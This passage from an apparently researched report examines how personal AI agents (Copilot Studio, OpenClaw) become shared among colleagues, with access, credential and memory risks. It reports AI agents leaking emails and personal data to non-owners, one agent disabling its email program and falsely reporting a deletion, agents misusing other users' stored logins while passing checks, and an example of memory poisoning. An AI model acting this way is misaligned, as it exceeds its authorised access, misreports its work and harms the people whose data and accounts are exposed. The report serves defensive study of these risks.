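Microsoft gives no counts for the ten misconfigurations, so its account doesn't show how often makers share agents that use the makers' own logins. The BeyondTrust researcher told TechNadu that agents "typically" act with the maker's access, but gave no number either.

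The nearest published figures measure other things:

| Source | Finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity, a security vendor, in an older report covered by CIO Influence | The average large organisation had more than 2,600 active copilots built on low-code platforms, and 63% of them were overshared | Whose login they used |
| Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report, based on its own usage records and a 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders | Nearly one in three employees had used unapproved AI agents at work | Whether the agents were shared |
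| Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security and covered by The Paypers | 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about | How many agents, and what they could reach |
| Augmentt survey of 193 professionals who manage other companies' IT, covered by PPC Land | 47% reported an AI-related data exposure or near miss at a client in the past year | The cause of each incident |

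Zenity's figure implies roughly 1,600 overshared copilots in an average large organisation. Even if only one in ten of them used maker credentials, staff could use about 160 agents to reach data with somebody else's login. One in ten is a guess, and all four sponsors sell products related to the risks they measured.

An employer can count its own agents that use maker credentials more easily than researchers can estimate how common they are in general. Microsoft has published ready-made searches for its security software, Defender, including one that finds published agents using maker credentials and another that finds MCP tools using them. Running both would take less effort than another survey and would count agents directly instead of collecting opinions.

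### What the inventory shows

Power Platform's inventory covers every agent staff have made in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, including drafts, but not older chatbots. According to Microsoft, it records each agent's owner, the number of individual viewers and groups with access, and whether the maker has shared the agent with the entire organisation. For each connector, it records whether the maker or the user provides the login. Several of these fields are still in preview, meaning they are unfinished.

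The table gives some invented versions of the purchaser's agent as the inventory would list them.

| Agent | Viewers listed | Groups listed | Login provided by | People who can use her access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purchaser alone | 0 | 0 | Maker | 1 |
| Shared with twelve colleagues by name | 12 | 0 | Maker | 13 |
| Shared with one group of 400 | 0 | 1 | Maker | 401 |
| Shared with the same group, with end-user credentials | 0 | 1 | User | 1 |
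| The purchaser alone, but finance reads a weekly summary | 0 | 0 | Maker | 1 |

An administrator who looked only for agents with many viewers would miss the group of 400. A better search would find every agent that has a login provided by its maker and that anyone else can access, then look up the size of each group. In the last row, finance might receive contract details that its staff aren't allowed to look up themselves. The inventory can't show this because nobody in finance has access to the agent.

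Microsoft's list of inventory fields for agents contains no measure of use. The inventory also leaves the "Modified on" column blank for agents, so a reviewer can't use it to see whether a maker has changed an agent since its approval. The separate Copilot Studio Kit provides usage figures for the past 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Monitor agents using Agent Inventory in Copilot Studio Kit*.

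### Warnings and limits on sharing

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio scans an agent before publication and warns the maker if it requires no login, uses maker credentials, or is shared with everyone in the organisation. The maker can continue anyway. If the purchaser publishes her agent for herself, she'll see the warning about maker credentials while she is the only user and can reasonably ignore it. Sharing the agent with twelve colleagues later would not meet either of the other two conditions.

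According to Microsoft, administrators can also limit sharing directly in Managed Environments by stopping makers from sharing agents with groups and setting a maximum number of individual viewers. A sample script sets the maximum at 20, the same as the old kit's threshold for asking a maker to justify an app. The maximum works only if the administrator also blocks sharing with groups, since one group could otherwise bring in hundreds of people.

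These limits apply only when somebody tries to share an agent. Microsoft states that people who already have access keep it, although the maker of an agent over the limit can only remove people, not add them, until the agent complies. The limits also don't apply to agents without a login, which would exempt the help-desk agent in Microsoft's own example. A limit of 20 would still let the purchaser share an agent that uses her login with all twelve colleagues, because it restricts only the number of people.

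The strongest existing control is a setting, off by default, that stops agents from using their makers' credentials. Microsoft warns that once an administrator turns it on for an environment, every tool of every agent there immediately requires the user's own login. Colleagues who relied on the maker's access would be asked to sign in, and some would have no account. Scheduled agents would fail because nobody is present to sign in.

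An employer could therefore allow maker credentials in the environments where staff build personal agents and block them in the environments where agents have other users. A maker who wanted to share her agent would have to move it, and the move would show which colleagues lacked their own access.

### The check announced for July 2026

The most direct response to the problem is a Microsoft feature called "Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing". According to Microsoft's (2026) July 1 roadmap entry, it is meant to prevent makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on unsafe identities, such as maker credentials. The public preview was due to start on July 24, 2026, according to a Microsoft customer notice reproduced by the IT company itelio. The check applies when a maker designs, publishes or shares an agent, and it also covers system credentials not intended for reuse.

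Microsoft planned general release for September 2026. The roadmap still listed the feature as in development in August, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced its general release since. The related switch on maker credentials is a reason for caution, because its planned release moved back eleven months. Handsontek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduced a notice that set the switch's general release for September 19, 2025, and a later notice gave August 25, 2026.

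The check could apply even when a maker wants to share an agent with just one colleague, unlike a threshold based on audience size. For example, it would stop the purchaser from sharing her agent with only the junior colleague until she changed the login. Microsoft's notice does not cover how the check treats low-risk uses, such as a postal-code lookup, or agents that makers shared before the preview.

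Since October 2026, Microsoft has also offered a third kind of login: some Copilot Studio agents can have their own Microsoft 365 accounts (Moore, 2026, *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*). Such an agent can work on a schedule without using the purchaser's login, and its actions can be distinguished from hers in a log. But if its account can read the contracts database, the junior colleague may still learn the discount. Somebody has to set the account's read access with the least privileged user in mind.

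### What a check at the moment of sharing misses

An agent's audience can grow without anyone sharing the agent again. If the purchaser shares it with her department's group, each new member gets access when the IT department adds them to the group. A check on the day she shared it would have covered, at most, the people who were in the group then.

The maker's access can also grow. If the purchaser becomes head of purchasing and the database lets her read every department's contracts, an agent that uses her login may be able to read them too, even though neither the agent nor its list of users has changed. The human resources department, which knows about the promotion, has no reason to know about the agent.

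Another gap appears when one agent calls another. Gomez (2026) points out in *Copilot Studio* that sharing an agent does not share the agents connected to it, so part of it may fail for a colleague. A connected agent can also have more rights than the agent that calls it. An agent that cannot delete records might call one that can, and a user could exploit this by asking the first agent to delete records. Checking the first agent's credentials might not reveal the problem.

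Gomez built a demonstration in which one agent passed orders to three others, for sales, finance and inventory. Copilot Studio's screens listed the same single tool for all three, but the exported definitions gave each a different set of permitted actions. The sales agent, for example, could not use the credit tools. A reviewer who relied on the screens would have thought the three agents had identical access.

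Gomez proposes that someone other than the maker test the full path with their own login before a team relies on an agent. This would find missing access. To find excessive access, an employer could have someone with few permissions ask for a record they should not be able to see. Repeating that test after a promotion, a new connection or a change in group membership would catch some problems that a single check on the first day cannot.

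The check still doesn't cover copies of an agent or people who read its output. A colleague who rebuilds the purchaser's agent for himself isn't sharing an agent, and neither is the purchaser when she emails finance a summary of contracts that only she may read. The check also wouldn't reduce the errors that colleagues fail to notice, because an agent with the right credentials can still enter a credit note as a charge.

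Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published in November 2026, advises that data protections "need to be reassessed as an agent's sources, audience, or capabilities change". It assigns this to an organisation's compliance administrator and data security team. To do it, they would need to know what has changed, and the purchaser, the IT department and human resources each know only part of that.

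## OpenClaw, a personal assistant placed in team channels

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that each owner installs on a computer of their choice and instructs through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. This makes it harder for an employer to track than Copilot Studio agents, which the employer can list because staff build them inside its own Microsoft account. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw and released it in November 2025. It began as a hobby project and had no extensive security testing before its release, according to *Case Study* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

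OpenClaw spread quickly and had 363,000 stars on GitHub by April 2026, according to United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization*, which also says it "was designed for exactly one user". But adding it to a Slack channel takes only a few lines of configuration.

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, receives chat messages, passes them to a language model and runs the tools that the model selects. By default, the agent has the same access as the computer account that installed it, so it can open any file its owner can, and it runs commands without asking her first. OpenClaw's developers say they chose these defaults intentionally for an installation with one trusted user.

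### What a colleague's message can set off

Suppose the purchaser runs OpenClaw on her work laptop, where she keeps the supplier contracts, and adds it to a Slack channel with her twelve colleagues. The junior colleague, who may not read the contracts, asks the agent about one supplier's discount:

1. OpenClaw checks that it accepts messages from this channel and that he mentioned the agent.
2. It loads the channel's conversation history and sends it to the language model with his question.
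3. The model decides to look in the contracts folder.
4. OpenClaw opens the folder with the purchaser's access and posts the discount in the channel.

Nothing checks whether he may read the contracts, as with a Copilot Studio agent that uses maker credentials. A Copilot Studio maker can usually switch the agent to the user's own login, but according to IMDA, OpenClaw had no built-in permissions for individual chat users in May 2026.

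In their May 2026 security guidance, OpenClaw's developers warned that anyone allowed to message a shared agent can make it run commands, use the browser or handle files, within the limits set for the agent as a whole. If the agent holds sensitive files or logins, any of those people could use it to extract them. The developers wrote that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

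The purchaser may also lose track of who can use the agent. The Slack example in OpenClaw's *Team setup* gives access to a whole channel instead of named individuals. The developers consider this sufficient for a private channel whose members the owner trusts, but recommend a list of permitted senders for broader channels. Without such a list, anyone who later joins the channel can use the agent, just as anyone who joins a group can use a Copilot Studio agent shared with that group.

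### Why separate conversation histories do not help

OpenClaw originally put all private messages into one conversation by default, so that an owner could switch between her phone and laptop. United Nations University warns that in a shared installation, this default can expose one user's history, files and access keys to another. By May 2026, the setup program gave each sender a separate history unless the owner had chosen otherwise.

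This setting prevents the model from receiving the purchaser's private messages when the junior colleague writes to it. It does not affect the third and fourth steps above, because the agent still has the same access to the same folder. OpenClaw's developers explain that the identifier of a session, their word for a conversation, only determines which history to load and does not grant or withhold permissions.

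OpenClaw saves conversation histories as files on the computer that runs it. According to IMDA, the agent can open files anywhere on that computer, including stored conversations and login tokens, unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to a restricted environment. Without sandboxing, the junior colleague could ask the agent, from his own conversation, to find the file that contains hers.

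### From one user to a trusting team

In May 2026 OpenClaw's developers recommended one user per computer, with one Gateway for that user. They accepted a company agent if everyone who used it belonged to the same trusted group, such as one team, and it did only business work. It also had to run on a dedicated machine or virtual machine, with its own accounts and browser profile, and without being signed in to anyone's personal accounts.

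By September they had made teams a normal use. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" as supported.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected users | One trusted person | One person, or a team whose members trust each other |
| Company agent | Acceptable under conditions | Supported, with a setup guide for teams |
| What anyone who can message the agent can use | All the tools it has | All the tools it has |
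| People who do not trust each other | Separate installations | Separate installations |
| Other conversations an unsandboxed agent can read by default | Those that the current one started | All on the same Gateway, including other users' |

The rule about authority did not change. OpenClaw wrote in a July page on using one agent with several people that everyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything the agent can do. Teams can now also assign a conversation to a colleague, see who is watching it, and give different roles to people who sign in to the browser interface. For instance, an owner can require guests to work in a sandbox with private storage instead of the agent's shared files. The developers call roles guardrails for collaboration and advise against relying on them to keep hostile users apart.

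Mutual trust is a weak test for an office because a team could meet the developers' condition and still break the employer's rules on access. The purchaser may trust the junior colleague completely, but her employer may have promised suppliers that only certain staff will see their prices. Separation of duties also applies to honest employees as well as dishonest ones. An approver would do better to ask whether everyone in the channel is already allowed to see and do everything the agent can.

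OpenClaw's default settings also remain those of a personal tool. In a comparison with a rival agent, its developers state that sandboxing and command approval are off by default, and they describe default OpenClaw as "a trusted single-operator assistant". A team that follows the setup guide without changing those two settings has a supported installation, but with protections meant for a single user.

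Records of who did what depend on how people sign in. With a shared password, everyone appears as the same owner. Personal sign-ins fix that, but the developers say OpenClaw attributes individual messages only on a best-effort basis, because it can merge instructions from several people into one turn of the agent's work. An auditor might know who took part in a conversation but not who gave a particular instruction, such as a request for a discount.

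### A default that widened twice

In February 2026 the developers had treated access to other people's conversations as a security problem. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how OpenClaw's tools for listing and reading conversations could expose one user's transcripts to another in shared installations. It rates the severity at 6.9 out of 10 and describes the practical risk as low where there is only one agent or all users trust each other. The fix, in version 2026.2.15, limited these tools by default to the current conversation and any that it had started.

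The developers then relaxed the limit in two steps. Version 2026.8.2 let an unsandboxed agent reach all of its own conversations, including those with other people (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) extended this access to the conversations of every agent on the same Gateway. If a team ran a purchasing agent and a recruitment agent together, a buyer could now ask the purchasing agent to search what colleagues had told the recruitment agent.

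The September trust model lists this default among the reported vulnerabilities that the developers usually close without action. They argue consistently that one Gateway serves one group of people who trust each other, and that anyone else needs a separate Gateway. Microsoft similarly decided in 2021 that open Power Apps lists were "by design". In both cases the documentation described the behaviour, and the people at risk were those who had not read it or had misunderstood who could get in.

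For an employer, the more serious problem is that the change affected existing installations. Explicit restrictions stayed in force, but anyone who had kept the default settings got the wider access on upgrading. The purchaser's agent could therefore have gained access even if no one had changed the agent, its instructions or its list of users since her manager approved them. The developers put a warning near the top of the release notes, telling people who run several agents on one Gateway to review access before upgrading. The purchaser might see that warning, but her manager probably would not.

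An approver also can't be expected to follow every release. Before version 2.0, the developers published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. A more realistic condition is that the owner writes the important restrictions into the configuration, where they survive an upgrade, instead of relying on defaults.

Even explicit settings need care:

- Limiting an agent to its own conversations still lets it read those of every colleague who uses it. Only the narrowest setting, called "self", confines it to the current conversation.
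- Sandboxing a conversation limits what the agent can reach from there, but agents outside the sandbox can still read that conversation's transcript.
- An owner can list which agents may contact each other. Deleting an agent removes it from the list, and if the list becomes empty, every agent can reach every other, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — cross-agent, session, and subagent tools*.

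The last of these could surprise an IT department cleaning up after an employee leaves, because deleting the only two agents on the list would open up all the others.

### Why the developers changed their minds

OpenClaw's developers say they added shared sessions because of their own experience building version 2.0. They were using their agents for more of the work and wanted to share tasks or hand them over, but they could not bring in a colleague without losing what the agent already knew. Steinberger wrote that everyone on the team had moved from agents on their own computers to one shared agent that "knows what everyone's working on", as quoted in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

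Their reason for the September default was convenience. Agents could now cooperate across a Gateway without the owner first having to enable two settings.

Both reasons are believable, and the OpenClaw team is an example of personal agents turning into a shared one. But the team is unusual because its members know the software in detail and because much of what they discuss with their agent concerns public code. Wide access to each other's conversations is less of a problem for them than it would be for a purchasing or human resources department.

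People had probably begun sharing OpenClaw long before the documentation supported it. In February the developers added a warning to OpenClaw's built-in security audit for settings that suggest several users, according to NewReleases' *openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.24-beta.1* (2026). These settings include a configured group chat or a rule that accepts messages from anyone. Alongside the warning, the developers advise people who share the agent deliberately to sandbox every conversation, limit file access to the agent's workspace and keep personal accounts off the machine, according to OpenClaw.

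This warning is one of the few existing checks that could respond to the first additional user. It would probably appear as soon as the purchaser added the agent to a Slack channel, whereas Microsoft's old kit waited for more than 20 users or a shared group. However, the warning goes to whoever runs the audit, so an employer would learn of the change only if it scheduled the audit and collected the results. The audit also reads settings, not messages, so it can't distinguish a channel where twelve people use the agent every day from one where nobody does.

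### Singapore's advice on three kinds of use

IMDA published its case study on May 14, 2026, to show how Singapore's governance framework for AI agents applies to OpenClaw. The study drew on the experience of two government bodies, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, and of companies that had tried the software, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

The case study distinguishes personal or developer experiments, internal business use, and customer-facing or public use. Each has its own level of acceptable risk, and higher-risk business settings need stronger safeguards, such as giving an agent the least access it needs and monitoring it continuously. An employee's successful experiment therefore doesn't justify using the same installation for a team. But the recommendations that follow form a single list, and IMDA does not describe how an employer would notice that an agent had moved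 from an experiment to internal business use, as happened with the purchaser's Slack channel.

Several of the recommendations would make the move safer:

- Run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, away from computers that hold sensitive data.
- Give the agent its own accounts instead of an employee's.
- Use several agents with narrow jobs in place of one with access to everything.
- Enforce human approval of risky actions through the system, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask first.
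- Test the restrictions by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do.
- Save the logs somewhere permanent, since the default folder is cleared whenever the computer restarts.

Without lasting logs, an employer that wanted to know when colleagues started using the purchaser's agent might find records going back only to the last time her laptop restarted.

IMDA also warns about memory poisoning, in which someone plants harmful instructions in the notes an agent keeps for later. In its example, one instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they send the company's financial data to an outsider. IMDA describes attackers planting such instructions through emails, web pages or documents. A shared agent gives them more routes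 because it handles material from more people, and there may be no single user who sees both instructions.

The case study reports that by late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and more than 10 critical. Part of the total reflects the attention that popular open-source software gets from researchers looking for faults, and the developers had already fixed many of the vulnerabilities. Still, before a team starts to depend on one employee's laptop, it has good reason to ask who will install the updates.

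IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, and concludes that accepting the risk should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked defaults. Four months later, the wider access to conversations was introduced as a default.

### An answer passed on at Meta

An agent's answer can reach a colleague even if nobody adds the agent to a team channel. In an incident reported at Meta in March 2026, an engineer consulted an AI agent, the agent answered a colleague, and the colleague acted on the answer. If the reports are accurate, the colleague relied on an agent that someone else had chosen, and a list of the agent's users might have included only the engineer.

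IMDA's examples of actions that need human approval are financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending external messages on the organisation's behalf. Replying to a colleague is not among them, although the reply may lead the colleague to take one of these actions. An employer could add a rule that an agent may draft replies to people other than its user, but the user must send them.

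### Managed versions

Organisations that want many people to use OpenClaw have mostly tried to add the separation it lacks. NVIDIA distributes a hardened version, NemoClaw, which confines the agent at the operating-system level. United Nations University has described how to deploy OpenClaw across an organisation without maintaining an altered copy of its code, and blames early security failures on installations that lacked isolation. The university reports that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026. China published security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers in March.

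IMDA advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw for mission-critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data. It recommends commercial-grade products with built-in identity and data controls instead. The organisations that contributed to its advice had all chosen to experiment with OpenClaw, so they would not include employers that simply banned it.

The purchaser's team could keep the benefit in two reasonable ways. The IT department could set up a new team agent on its own machine, with accounts that can read only what every member may read. Or each colleague could have their own installation that uses their own access. The second option gives the junior colleague no access to the contracts, but it creates 13 installations to correct and update. Moving the purchaser's personal agent into the channel takes less work than either, so it is the most likely choice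 if nobody has to ask first.

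## Experiments with one agent and several users

Researchers can test an AI agent with one user and then with several to find out what the extra people change. Nobody makes that comparison when colleagues start using somebody's OpenClaw agent. In 2026, several groups gave one agent multiple users, or let it read one user's notes while it served another, and counted what went wrong. Other researchers measured the benefits of shared memory, the notes that an agent writes while serving one user and may read while serving another.

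### What agents did for people other than their owners

OpenClaw's developers expect everyone who can message an agent to trust each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without that trust. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, gave them email accounts and connected them to two Discord chat servers. Each agent had an owner who had configured it and could change its permissions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the systems.

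The agents did a great deal for people who were not their owners:

- They carried out most requests that did not look harmful, such as running commands and transferring files.
- One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.
- Another refused to give out a Social Security number, but later disclosed the same number in an email, along with bank and medical details. The researchers had invented this information and planted it in the mailbox.
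- In a separate incident, the agent that gave out the list of 124 emails disabled its own email program to protect a different non-owner's secret. Its owner had to reinstall the program, and the message was still in the online mailbox, although the agent had reported deleting it.

The agents did refuse some requests. One would not arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed his private email address in the same exchange. Refusals seem to have depended more on whether a request looked suspicious than on who made it. A colleague's ordinary question rarely looks suspicious, even if the colleague isn't allowed to see the answer.

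Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of serious faults rather than trying to estimate failure rates. They gave the agents unrestricted access to their own machines and recruited people who wanted to cause trouble. Their eleven case studies are good evidence that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often the failures would happen in a purchasing department.

### Conflicting instructions, private data and meetings

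Muses-Bench provides the missing rates, though for simulated offices. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, used it to test 26 models on three kinds of task:

- **Instructions:** users with different levels of authority send requests, some of which conflict. The model has to follow the person with more authority and still do everything that doesn't conflict.
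- **Access:** the model holds restricted information, such as salaries, and a list of people who may see it. Some of the others falsely claim permission or put pressure on the model.
- **Meetings:** the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

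| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Carrying them out | Withholding data from unauthorised users | Answering authorised users | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |

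GPT-5.6 Sol protected the restricted data almost perfectly, but it failed about 40% of the people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 served more of them but leaked more restricted data. Its protection fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short demonstration would have made it look safer than it was. Conflicts between users reduced accuracy for nearly every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, satisfied 86% of the requirements when users agreed and 62% when they did not.

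The researchers also reran some tasks with a single person speaking, using four older models. For meetings, one organiser answered from the same calendars the participants had used, and success rose by 15 to 32 points. The constraints had not changed, so the main difficulty was evidently keeping track of separate people.

Results on the access task were less uniform. All four models answered authorised users more reliably when no one else was present, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 60.3 to 99.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also protected the data better against a lone attacker. But the other three leaked more when alone with the attacker, and GPT-5.2's protection score fell from 100 to 68.1. A test with one person would therefore have overstated how useful GPT-5.2 would be to a team and understated how well it would protect the team's data.

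Group chats are a harder setting for privacy because every reply reaches everyone. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants that know one user's private information and speak for that user in a workplace chat. They leaked substantially more than in one-to-one conversations. Existing defences prevented only some of the leaks and made the assistants somewhat less useful. With N recipients and K private facts, an assistant has to make N × K correct decisions about who may learn what. If the purchaser's agent knew five confidential facts, it would face 60 such decisions in a channel with twelve colleagues, compared with five in a chat with one.

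### One user's request and another user's wrong answer

In Muses-Bench, users compete for the agent's attention at the same time. Shared memory also lets a user affect someone who arrives weeks later. Suppose the purchaser asks her agent for last month's spending without VAT because her report excludes it. If the agent stores that request as an example of how to total spending, the laboratory buyer may later get a total that leaves out VAT, though he never asked for that.

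Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *No Attacker Needed*. They wrote 34 requests that were reasonable for the person making them but wrong for somebody else. For instance, one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, while another means the calendar year. Other requests were to round costs or to count each patient only once. For each request, they chose up to three later tasks that the agent could complete correctly on its own, then ran these tasks with and without the request in its memory.

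One agent answered questions about two databases of hospital records, and the other managed a simulated Slack workspace. The earlier request spoiled more than half of the later runs in all three settings. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each interaction to remove personal preferences and local conventions before the agent stored it.

| Setting | Later runs spoiled | After rewriting the stored notes |
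|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital records, eICU database | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III database | 60% | 41% |

Rewriting worked well for Slack because the memory there consisted of conversation. The hospital agent also stored the program code it had used to answer each question, and rewriting left that code unchanged. One user had wanted only the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate. Rewriting removed this preference from the text, but the stored code still calculated a range, so a later user got 26 instead of the correct −1.

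With the eICU database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that the agent presented as normal. With MIMIC-III the figure was 59%, and in the other failures the agent gave no result, which at least alerts the user. In the earlier formula for unnoticed errors, shared memory can raise both the error rate and the share of errors that a colleague misses, because the colleague doesn't know which convention the agent has inherited.

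The 57% to 71% figures are not estimates for an ordinary office. The researchers wrote the earlier and later requests to resemble each other, and the hospital agent read four of only five stored examples each time, so it was almost certain to find the misleading one. An agent searching thousands of notes would find such an example less often. The experiment mainly shows what an agent does once it has retrieved the wrong note. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

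### Three steps from a stored login to a changed account

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated finding a note from acting on it. They studied a more serious mistake, in which an agent uses one person's login while it works for another. They divided the harm into three steps:

- **Exposure:** another user's login appears in the text that the model works from.
- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in the other user's account.
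- **State:** something in that account changes.

If the laboratory buyer asks a shared agent to order gloves, the agent may find the purchaser's login for the supplier's website in its memory. It may then sign in as her, and it may place the order on her account. Harm of this kind requires all three steps, so its probability is a product:

P(account changed) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(changed, if used)

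The equation holds exactly in the researchers' test environment, where an agent could get another user's login only from its notes and could change an account only by signing in to it. In an office where colleagues can edit each other's files, an agent could also do damage without using another user's login.

The test environment, AppWorld, simulates apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo for 99 fictional people. So and colleagues put all 763 of these people's past logins into one store and gave the agent the five notes that best matched each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included somebody else's login. The researchers tried 54 combinations of ways to write, search for and limit the notes. Exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user eliminated it.

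Yet the agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used one in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used one in none of 30 runs with the second wording. The agents could always look up the right password through an official channel, and they normally did. An employer that counted only how often an agent received somebody else's login from shared memory would therefore greatly overestimate the harm.

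### When the only login belongs to someone else

Agents behaved differently when the memory lacked the user's own login and contained someone else's that looked like hers. The researchers gave seven models 35 tasks each, with a memory that held the user's correct logins for several apps, except one that they had replaced with another person's valid login. When a heading described the list as credentials from "my previous sessions", each model used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. No model used that login without the memory.

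The other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates for the three steps multiply to 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. The first rate is 1 because the researchers included the other person's login in every run. The 84.7% from the full store should not be used in its place, because most exposures there involved several logins or logins that did not look like the user's own.

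When the researchers restored the user's own login alongside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. Offering three logins from other people instead of one also reduced misuse, to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, perhaps because several logins make it obvious that the list does not belong to a single user.

So and colleagues designed this stress test to show the effect of wording, not to estimate how common misuse is. Still, the test resembles the day a personal agent gains a second user. Until then, the agent's memory holds only the purchaser's logins, and there has been no reason to record whose they are. The first colleague to use the agent would be in nearly the same position as the users in the test. The effect is much like that of maker credentials in Copilot Studio, except that nobody has to select a setting.

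Ordinary measures of success could miss the problem. In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. In one, DeepSeek bought earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that serve groups, also found unauthorised actions in tasks that appeared successful. So and colleagues' count of changed accounts understates the harm because it leaves out reading, which made up most of the misuse in Gmail.

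### Naming the owner of each login

So and colleagues varied the wording around the same login. The table shows how many of the 35 runs used the foreign one.

| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
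| The same, with a warning that some sessions were for other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note about an earlier session, without an owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Note about an earlier session for a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the notes name their owner. Across 305 paired runs, including an earlier set of 30 tasks for two of the models, adding the name cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Nearly all of the improvement came from DeepSeek, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b, because the other three models rarely misused the notes even without the name.

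When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each used another user's login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it. This suggests the agents were not simply matching names to email addresses. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins worked less well than giving the owner's name. DeepSeek still used another user's login in 13 runs, and Sonnet in 25.

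Naming a login's owner helps only if the name is correct. When the researchers wrote the requester's name beside somebody else's login, DeepSeek used the login in 32 of 35 runs with one wording and 13 with another, and Sonnet used it in 30 and 19. The name therefore has to come from the system that signed the user in, not from what someone typed in a chat. Naming owners in notes about earlier sessions also slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. With a memory that held only the user's own logins, each of three models completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than with no memory.

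Even with accurate names, the model still makes the decision, but an access check outside the model keeps the wrong login from reaching it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, in which any one of three measures stopped one user's notes from reaching another user: dividing the store by user, filtering notes by owner during the search, or checking each note's owner before the model received it.

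Access checks have to cover every route to the notes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a memory service in live use. The service kept different customers' notes apart, but an agent requesting a note by its ID number could get one meant for another agent or team at the same customer. The operator fixed the gap during the study. The researchers, some of whom work for Caura.ai, also found that a filter against near-duplicates could reject a correction before the service compared it with the note it contradicted. They studied groups of cooperating agents, but a human user's correction could presumably be lost the same way.

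### What shared memory improves

An employer could avoid most of these problems by giving every user a separate memory, but each agent would then have to learn the same lessons separately. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured the effect of this repetition. In their design, ShareMem, each person keeps her own agent and preferences. A language model turns past tasks into general lessons, such as how to complete a type of form, and adds them to a pool that all the agents can read.

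With four models, sharing lessons gave better average results than purely private memory on all three tests:

- **Using websites:** the share of steps that the agent got right rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points.
- **Personal errands, such as deliveries and travel:** average success rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points.
- **Coding to a user's rules:** scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Sharing only lessons worked better than also sharing other people's preferences. On the coding test, Gemma 4 scored 57.6 with shared lessons but 50.1 when it could also see colleagues' preferences, below the 56.9 it scored with only the user's own preferences. The researchers had labelled the colleagues' preferences with their source and presented them as hints. This experiment used different models and tasks from Yang, Li and colleagues' study, and it supports their finding that one person's conventions can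 spoil another's results.

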